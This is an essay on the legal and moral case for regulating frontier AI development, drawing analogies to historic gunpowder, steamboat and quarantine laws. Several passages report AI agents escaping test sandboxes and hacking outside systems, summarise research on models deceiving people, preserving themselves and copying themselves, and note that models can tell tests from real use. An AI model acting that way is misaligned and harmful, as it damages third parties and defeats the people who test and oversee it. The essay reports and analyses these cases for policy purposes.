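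Montana still sues AI companies. In October 2026 its attorney general and seven others filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, turned Montana's law into a model for other states. In 2025, Ohio legislators proposed a right-to-compute statute, and New Hampshire legislators proposed a constitutional amendment.

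The choice between a statute and an amendment matters because one legislature cannot bind the next by ordinary law. If Montana's legislature passed a law in 2027 requiring licenses for frontier training, it would prevail over the earlier act wherever the two conflicted. Under *Stone v. Mississippi*, even a contract would not bind a later legislature on public health.

Montana's legislators tried to give the right a firmer basis by declaring, in Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025), that the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution already include a right to own and use technological tools. Courts decide what the constitution means, and a legislative finding does not bind them. If they agreed, later legislatures would have to respect the right. Until they do, the act mainly restrains cities, counties and state agencies. It also gives opponents of a future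 licensing bill a political argument, but it does not restrict Congress.

### Federal pre-emption

A valid federal law pre-empts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with it. The commerce power that let Congress license steamboat engineers would almost certainly let it license companies that sell AI models across the country. Congress could also pre-empt the state safety laws and put little in their place. By December 2026 it had neither required such licenses nor pre-empted the state laws.

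President Trump opposed many state AI laws and in December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but its claim about agencies is too broad, because Congress can authorise an agency to make rules that override state law. An agency that tried this for AI would have to find that authority in an existing statute.

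In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

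### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated its own confidential bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies that evaluate models would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

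Requiring an imminent danger makes sense for emergencies, such as when a mayor blows up a house to stop a nearby fire. But New York never had to prove that forty pounds of gunpowder in a dry cellar was about to explode. Anthropic's test would apply the standard for emergency demolition to a decision that governments have usually made with preventive rules. Officials would also have to prove the danger of each model separately, much as the prosecutors did in *Sands*, and Shaw thought such trials were a poor way to set a limit.

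A court hearing protects developers from officials who are mistaken or biased. Yick Wo would have been better off if San Francisco had needed to prove to a judge that his laundry was a fire risk. Congress could keep the hearing but require proof of a serious risk instead of an imminent one.

The usefulness of the power depends largely on how the final text defines "imminent". Suppose tests show that a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, but nobody is known to be planning an attack. The government could act in time if the danger counts as imminent once the developer is ready to release the model, but the power would be nearly useless if the government first had to identify an actual plot.

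### Training in one state, selling in another

Courts read the Constitution's commerce clause as limiting how states may regulate businesses in other states, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The producers complained that the law would change farming across the country, but the Court held that this effect alone did not make the law invalid.

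By the same reasoning, New York could probably require a licence before a company offered a model to New Yorkers, wherever the company had trained it, but the state would have to treat local and outside companies alike. It would have much more trouble punishing a company for training a model in Texas that nobody used in New York. Federal judges limited Louisiana's steamboat law in a similar way.

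States therefore have stronger authority over the sale of AI than over its development, except where the development happens within their borders. This gives California unusual influence, because several leading AI companies are based there. Other states' authority has a serious gap if a model can do damage before anyone sells it, as some have by hacking outside systems during tests.

### Is an AI model speech?

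The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that require a licence to publish. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged federal rules that required a licence to export encryption software, including by posting it online. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled in his favour in 1999, treating the source code as speech. The court then withdrew the decision for a rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide again.

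In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court agreed that computer code is speech, but it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. That reasoning fits AI models better than Bernstein's case does. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are useful almost entirely because a computer can run them, whereas mathematicians read Bernstein's code to learn how it worked.

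A developer's free-speech claim would be weakest against a requirement to get a licence for training, since the requirement would apply whatever the model later produced. The claim would be stronger against a rule that stopped the developer from publishing its model's weights for anyone to download. It would be strongest against a rule restricting a model's output, although the law is unsettled even there. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

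Developers could also challenge the disclosure laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. The judges thought this forced the companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A report on whether a model can help make a weapon is closer to the factual safety information that governments have long required on products, so SB 53 has a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

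### Lawsuits to stop development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, asking a San Francisco court to go much further than any of these statutes. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. It then quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger of their work, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent.

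*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than the best systems they had on the day of the filing. The plaintiffs also want to bar them from letting AI systems conduct or direct research on building more capable AI.

California's unfair competition law lets a court order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. Nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta list five such practices in their complaint, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). Private plaintiffs must also show that they have lost money or property. The nonprofits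 say they had to divert resources from other work (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). California's highest court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case.

A public nuisance claim has some advantages for the plaintiffs because it can cover a serious threat as well as a past injury. The reported hacking gives them firmer evidence than the prosecutors had in *Sands*, where nothing had exploded. But that evidence best supports an order to contain AI agents more securely. To justify stopping all progress, the plaintiffs would have to persuade the judge that no milder order could prevent the catastrophes they fear.

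The companies can also argue that California's legislature considered these risks in SB 53 and chose disclosure. Justice Spencer's dissent in *Sands* suggests the reply that a statute can add to the common law of nuisance without replacing it. Still, a judge may hesitate to impose a far stricter rule than the legislature did. The judge would also have to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another, and would have no inspectors to check. Hetzscholdt concludes that the plaintiffs have substantial evidence of real safety problems, but that the order they want is considerably harder to justify. As of 13 November no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

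Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for something narrower. He sued OpenAI in June, and in September he asked a state court to stop the company from developing new models without third-party guardrails, Law360 reported in *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. He also wanted to bar minors from ChatGPT. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reported that his reasons included incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken into outside servers and government websites.

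Uthmeier's request is easier to defend because OpenAI could keep developing models if it accepted outside checks. But the court would in effect be creating a licence for one company, while its competitors could carry on without one. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, notes that by then an OpenAI spokesperson had said the company paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the pause.

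### Britain

Parliament could require a licence to train a frontier model, or ban such training, in an ordinary Act that no British court could strike down. Judges can declare an Act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property and expression, but the Act stays in force unless Parliament or ministers change it. Courts can, however, quash regulations made under an Act if ministers exceed the powers Parliament gave them. The main limit on Parliament is practical, because most of the leading developers train their models in other countries. Parliament could keep a dangerous model off the British market, but it would need those countries' help to stop developers there from building it.

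## Whether AI development is like the old dangerous trades

A legislature can have the legal power to restrict AI development and still treat developers unfairly by using it. Supporters of restriction can answer the charge of unfairness with an argument drawn from the gunpowder laws:

1. People who run dangerous trades hold their property subject to public safety.
2. A legislature may therefore make preventive rules before anyone has been hurt.
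3. Frontier AI development endangers other people in the same way as those trades did.
4. So a legislature that restricts it wrongs no developer.

American courts accepted the first two premises for gunpowder, fire and disease, and Mill's principles allow them for a powder store too. In both cases, a preventive rule had to have a real connection to the danger and treat equally dangerous people alike, so the conclusion covers only restrictions that meet both conditions. A law that let one company train a model but stopped a rival from training an equally dangerous one would wrong the rival even if all three premises were true.

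Most of the dispute is about the third premise. A powder store put lives at serious risk, its neighbours had not agreed to that risk, and damages paid after an explosion could not help the dead. The argument works only if AI development shares these features.

### Consent and compensation

The lack of consent is the easiest to show. A patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-run cyberattack may never have used the model involved. The public benefits from AI without thereby agreeing to its risks, just as the neighbours of a powder store benefited from having powder on sale without agreeing to live beside fifty barrels of it.

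A developer might also be unable to pay for the worst accidents. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) points out that a company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to guard against larger losses. Trout adds that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. The paper proposes a remedy taken from nuclear power, in which developers would be liable for a catastrophe without proof of fault, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance, giving insurers a reason to inspect them. Insurance would help pay for damaged property, but it cannot compensate the people a disaster kills, and Trout does not offer it as a full substitute for regulation.

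Some AI dangers, such as a model helping an amateur make a weapon, are more like poison than gunpowder because they depend on a person's misuse. Checks on who uses the model would be the counterpart to Mill's register of poison buyers. In *Time* in 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a related objection to a California bill, SB 1047, arguing that it targeted the development of models when it should have targeted bad acts.

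A model that does damage nobody asked for is more like gunpowder, and this danger is the most direct reason to regulate development itself. The other reason is that controls on users may fail. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is widely used, and that models spread quickly.

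### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. The report came nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment.

All four of Anthropic's cases happened in the kind of test it runs before releasing a model, so development can injure outsiders even if the developer never sells anything. Anthropic also misjudged the problem at first. It called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the instructions described a simulation but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had misread evidence that the systems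 were real. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

The incidents are much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. Anthropic found that the models kept to the exercise, did not work together and did not hide what they had done. The exercise was a simulated cyberattack, and the models ran without the safeguards that protect the public versions. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. This is Anthropic's own account, although it has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently.

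### Known dangers and forecasts

Experts disagree about whether the gravest AI accidents are possible, as well as how likely they are. New York's legislators, by contrast, had centuries of explosions to learn from, and even in *Sands* the parties disagreed only about how likely an explosion was in a well-built store.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) separates documented harms from those that remain uncertain. Criminals already use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and evidence of its use in real cyberattacks is growing. Expert opinion varies greatly on loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The risk from biological weapons falls between these. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. A town would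 have had good reason to keep an unfamiliar explosive outside its limits on the same evidence, even though failing to rule out a danger does not show that it is likely.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies to judge how good that evidence is. The studies cover eight traits that could make a system hard to control, such as deceiving people strategically, preserving itself and copying itself without help. Three authors assessed whether each study's test measured the intended trait, covered the whole of it, and would give the same result outside the laboratory.

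Six of the eight traits were rated "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the trait but has serious gaps. The two studies of self-copying conflicted, and the evidence tended to suggest that models do not understand their own situation. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use.

Sceptics can fairly cite this review. Three of its six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, so the modest verdict is unlikely to reflect a bias against the risk. The review also selected studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. But "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster, and the studies covered systems only up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues add that realistic tests of the most dangerous traits may be impossible, since no responsible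 researcher would let a system loose to see whether it escapes. A government that insisted on such proof would have to wait for an accident. The 2026 incidents accidentally provided some real-world evidence, but only of recklessness in doing an assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond that task.

Scharre concludes in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that a government that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly act too late. Bengio and colleagues warn that early rules can entrench measures that do not work, while late ones can leave people exposed.

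The third premise is about as well supported for break-ins and similar damage as it was for many of the old trades. The evidence also shows that catastrophe is a real possibility, but nobody can estimate its probability well. That is enough to justify rules that impose a modest burden, especially rules that would produce better evidence. Justifying a ban also requires deciding how much weight to give an unknown chance of an enormous loss. Under *Jacobson* a legislature may make that judgment, though it may judge wrongly.

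### Copies, speech and the cost of delay

An official who moved forty pounds of gunpowder from a shop to the magazine knew that the shop no longer held it, but an AI model is a file that can be copied without removing the original. The AI researcher Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The best openly available models are about a terabyte in size and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Even a developer who deleted a dangerous model could not prove to another country that no copy survived, so Barnett thinks governments would have to stop such a model before anyone trained it.

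Easy copying therefore strengthens the case for acting early, but it also makes it harder for any one government to succeed. New York could protect itself from gunpowder whatever Philadelphia did, whereas a model trained abroad can reach New York in minutes. Infection is a closer comparison than gunpowder because it also multiplies and crosses borders. A port that imposed quarantine after the disease had spread was too late.

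AI development also includes research that people publish and discuss, and limiting that research is the measure that least resembles a gunpowder law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to accept licensing for models more readily than secrecy for AI research. To defend secrecy, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Yet Peter Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, because researchers would otherwise learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

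AI also differs from most of the old dangerous trades in its range of uses. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* compares AI to electricity and the transistor, and recommends regulating the whole system in which an institution uses an AI tool. Steam power had a similar range in the nineteenth century, driving mills and trains as well as boats. Congress responded to explosions on steamboats by having their boilers tested, without limiting steam power in general. A rule for the largest training runs is much narrower than a rule for all AI, but it still affects models that people mostly use for harmless work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that governments already regulate other industries, such as drugs and chemicals, whose products are valuable but can be misused. Having many good uses therefore does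 not exempt an industry from regulation, though it is a reason to write the rules carefully.

AI already benefits health care, scientific research and education, so delaying it can do harm. A merchant who had to fetch gunpowder from across town lost an hour, but a patient could die because a drug arrived two years late. That patient has not consented to the delay, just as people living near a powder store had not consented to the danger.

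Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 shows how a safety rule can go wrong in this way. Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Members were thinking of steam engines that could weigh more than twelve tons, but the speed limit also applied to the light motor cars of the 1890s. Parliament did not raise it until 1896. Critics blame the law for Britain's late start in making cars.

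Defenders of a pause on AI can reply that a government can lift a pause but cannot recall a model that has spread. This is a strong reason to accept some delay when the possible loss is enormous. But lifting the pause would not bring back people who died waiting for a treatment, so a longer pause needs better evidence.

### Twenty-eight pounds and 10²⁶ operations

The training threshold in the California and New York laws looks like a modern version of New York's 28-pound cap, and neither figure seems to be based on a measurement of danger. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or steps of arithmetic, comes from an October 2023 presidential order that is no longer in force. Scharre writes that it was "not chosen to reflect known hazards". It was about five times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, and more than any publicly known model had used at the time.

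The 28-pound cap on powder went out of date slowly because that amount made much the same explosion in 1788 as in 1763, even though the city around it had changed. By contrast, a given amount of computing power produces a more capable model every year.

Scharre projects that training a model will get cheaper for two reasons. Chips improve, so the price of a given amount of computing halves every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations that cost $155 million in 2024 would cost about $30 million in 2029. Developers also find better methods, which halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every 8.4 months. Together, these improvements would cut the cost of matching a 2024 model trained at the threshold to around $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028, when a run of 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold, would be enough. If gunpowder had improved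 at that rate, a shopkeeper's 28 pounds would have had the force of 2,800 pounds after four years.

The methods may be improving faster than Scharre's figure, which amounts to a saving of a little under threefold a year. Peter Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the highest rate, a hundredfold saving would take less than fourteen months.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. Developers have increased the computing power they use faster than chips have become cheaper, so the cost of training at the frontier has risen, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. It also misses small models that are as capable as the dangerous ones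 of a few years earlier.

Scharre would raise the threshold if the aim is to watch only the most advanced models, and lower it if models at that level turn out to be dangerous. Keeping it at 10²⁶ also has some value, because it would slow the spread of abilities that only much larger models have today. The European Union's AI Act, which presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk, lets officials change the number but gives no formula for doing so.

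AI developers also have more ways around a limit than London's powder dealers had. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four, including refining a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models and letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. It finds that none of the threshold rules it examined imposes any duty on running a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that the first stage of training, which early rules measured, has become less important relative to later training and the computing a model uses when it runs. Computing power is also harder for inspectors to check than gunpowder, which a fire warden could weigh. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the computing power a developer reports.

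In Shaw's example of the powder magazine, the agreed limits of 200 and 2,000 feet differed by a factor of ten. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals to ban training above a set number of operations, and their limits differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The lowest limit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prevent anyone from repeating the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The agreement would also monitor runs above 10²² operations, about a week's work for sixteen high-end chips, which hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed by accident. The two loosest proposals would let a developer with permission use about three hundred times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3 did. With so little agreement about the range, supporters of any of these limits need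 evidence about the danger.

### SB 1047 and the steamboat laws

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to a law-school blog post by Will Wood, the bill's main provisions would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, have a shutdown mechanism in place before training a model, undergo an outside audit every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

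The bill covered only models that both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but it could not have lowered the cost threshold. On Scharre's projection, the price of training a model with 10²⁶ operations would have fallen below $100 million around the middle of 2025. The bill would then not have covered a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, even before the first audits were due.

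Legal criticism of SB 1047 has also compared it to the steamboat acts. The act of 1838 did not define a "sound" boiler, and SB 1047 similarly left important technical details to a state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models. On this view, California should have learned from the later acts, which set definite tests, put one national service in charge and regulated the operation of boats as well as their construction.

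The criticism is right that "reasonable care" gives a developer little guidance, and a national inspectorate would suit companies that sell across the country. But Congress could set a boiler test in 1852 because engineers had been studying explosions for two decades. Nobody yet has an equivalent test of whether a model will stay under control. Precise rules written too early can fail, as the rule on iron steering gear did. SB 1047's board, which could revise its rules, was arguably the part of the bill closest to the later steamboat system, in which the supervising inspectors made common rules.

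Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. The Explosives Act of 1875 avoided this problem by covering anything made to explode, whatever its size, but there is no equally simple test for dangerous AI.

### Matching the old instruments to AI

Most of the old instruments have a rough counterpart in current proposals for AI:

| Old instrument | AI measure | How well the match holds |
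|---|---|---|
| Licence for a powder factory | Approval before training or release | Well as a procedure, but plans reveal less about the danger |
| Boiler inspection | Outside tests and audits | Partly, because there is no agreed test |
| Distance from houses | Isolation from the internet | Well during testing, but not after release |
| Public powder magazine | Secure storage of model weights | Partly, because a thief can take a copy |
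| Demolition to stop a fire | Emergency shutdown | Only while the developer controls every copy |

Proposals to license frontier AI go back at least to 2023. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, recommended safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some way to enforce the standards. One option was to license the release of frontier models and perhaps their development. They conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute.

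Mark and Scher draw on the American regulators for aircraft, drugs and nuclear power. A nuclear company needs one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it, much like the owner of a powder factory under the 1875 act. An AI law could use the same two steps. But an official in 1875 could read from the plan how much powder each building would hold. A training plan lists the computing power and the data, and nobody can reliably predict from these what the model will be able to do. A training licence would therefore have to rely on conditions, such as security measures and tests during training, and the main decision would have to wait until the model exists.

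How well inspection works depends on what the inspector may do with a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework under which a federal body would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block the release. If the evaluation ran past a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Lawmakers could instead let AI inspectors refuse a certificate, as steamboat inspectors could after 1852. Because there are only about five leading developers, the government could run the tests itself. The tests would still be harder than a boiler test, because AI models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

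Physical distance gives little protection from AI, since a model in a remote data centre can attack a computer on another continent. The equivalent safeguard is to cut the test environment off from the internet, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The location of the chips still matters because inspectors need to know where to look, so Peter Barnett would gather all large clusters into monitored data centres.

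Secure storage is a weaker parallel. A theft of gunpowder from New York's magazine would leave a cask missing, but the owner of an AI model may not notice that someone has copied its weights, because the original stays in place.

Shutting down an AI model in an emergency is easier to justify than blowing up a house to stop a fire, because the developer keeps the model and can restart it when the danger has passed. This also weakens the case for compensation, though customers who depend on the model could lose a lot. A shutdown order to the developer would not stop other people from running copies they already have.

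### Permission and duty

The four-step argument shows at most that a legislature may restrict AI development, not that it must. None of the judges in *Sands* suggested that the legislature had wronged the neighbours by failing to limit gunpowder in Brooklyn. Shaw left legislators to decide which restraints were necessary, including whether any were.

On Locke's view or Rodriguez's, a government does have a moral duty to act against grave and preventable dangers, because ignoring them would fail the people it exists to protect. Anyone who argues that this duty requires a particular restriction on AI would have to show that the danger is likely or severe enough, that the restriction would reduce it, that the benefits would outweigh the harm from delay, and that the restriction is a better use of the government's effort than the alternatives. Uuk and colleagues say that weak evidence is no excuse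 for inaction, but they also warn regulators against neglecting risks supported by stronger evidence.

A duty to investigate is easier to defend, because a government cannot tell whether it should restrict a technology until it knows how dangerous the technology is. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute to study boilers eight years before Congress regulated them. Peter Barnett would add a duty to keep the option of restraint open, for instance by tracking AI chips while only a few factories make them. He assumes that governments might one day want to halt AI development, but they would not have to decide that now.
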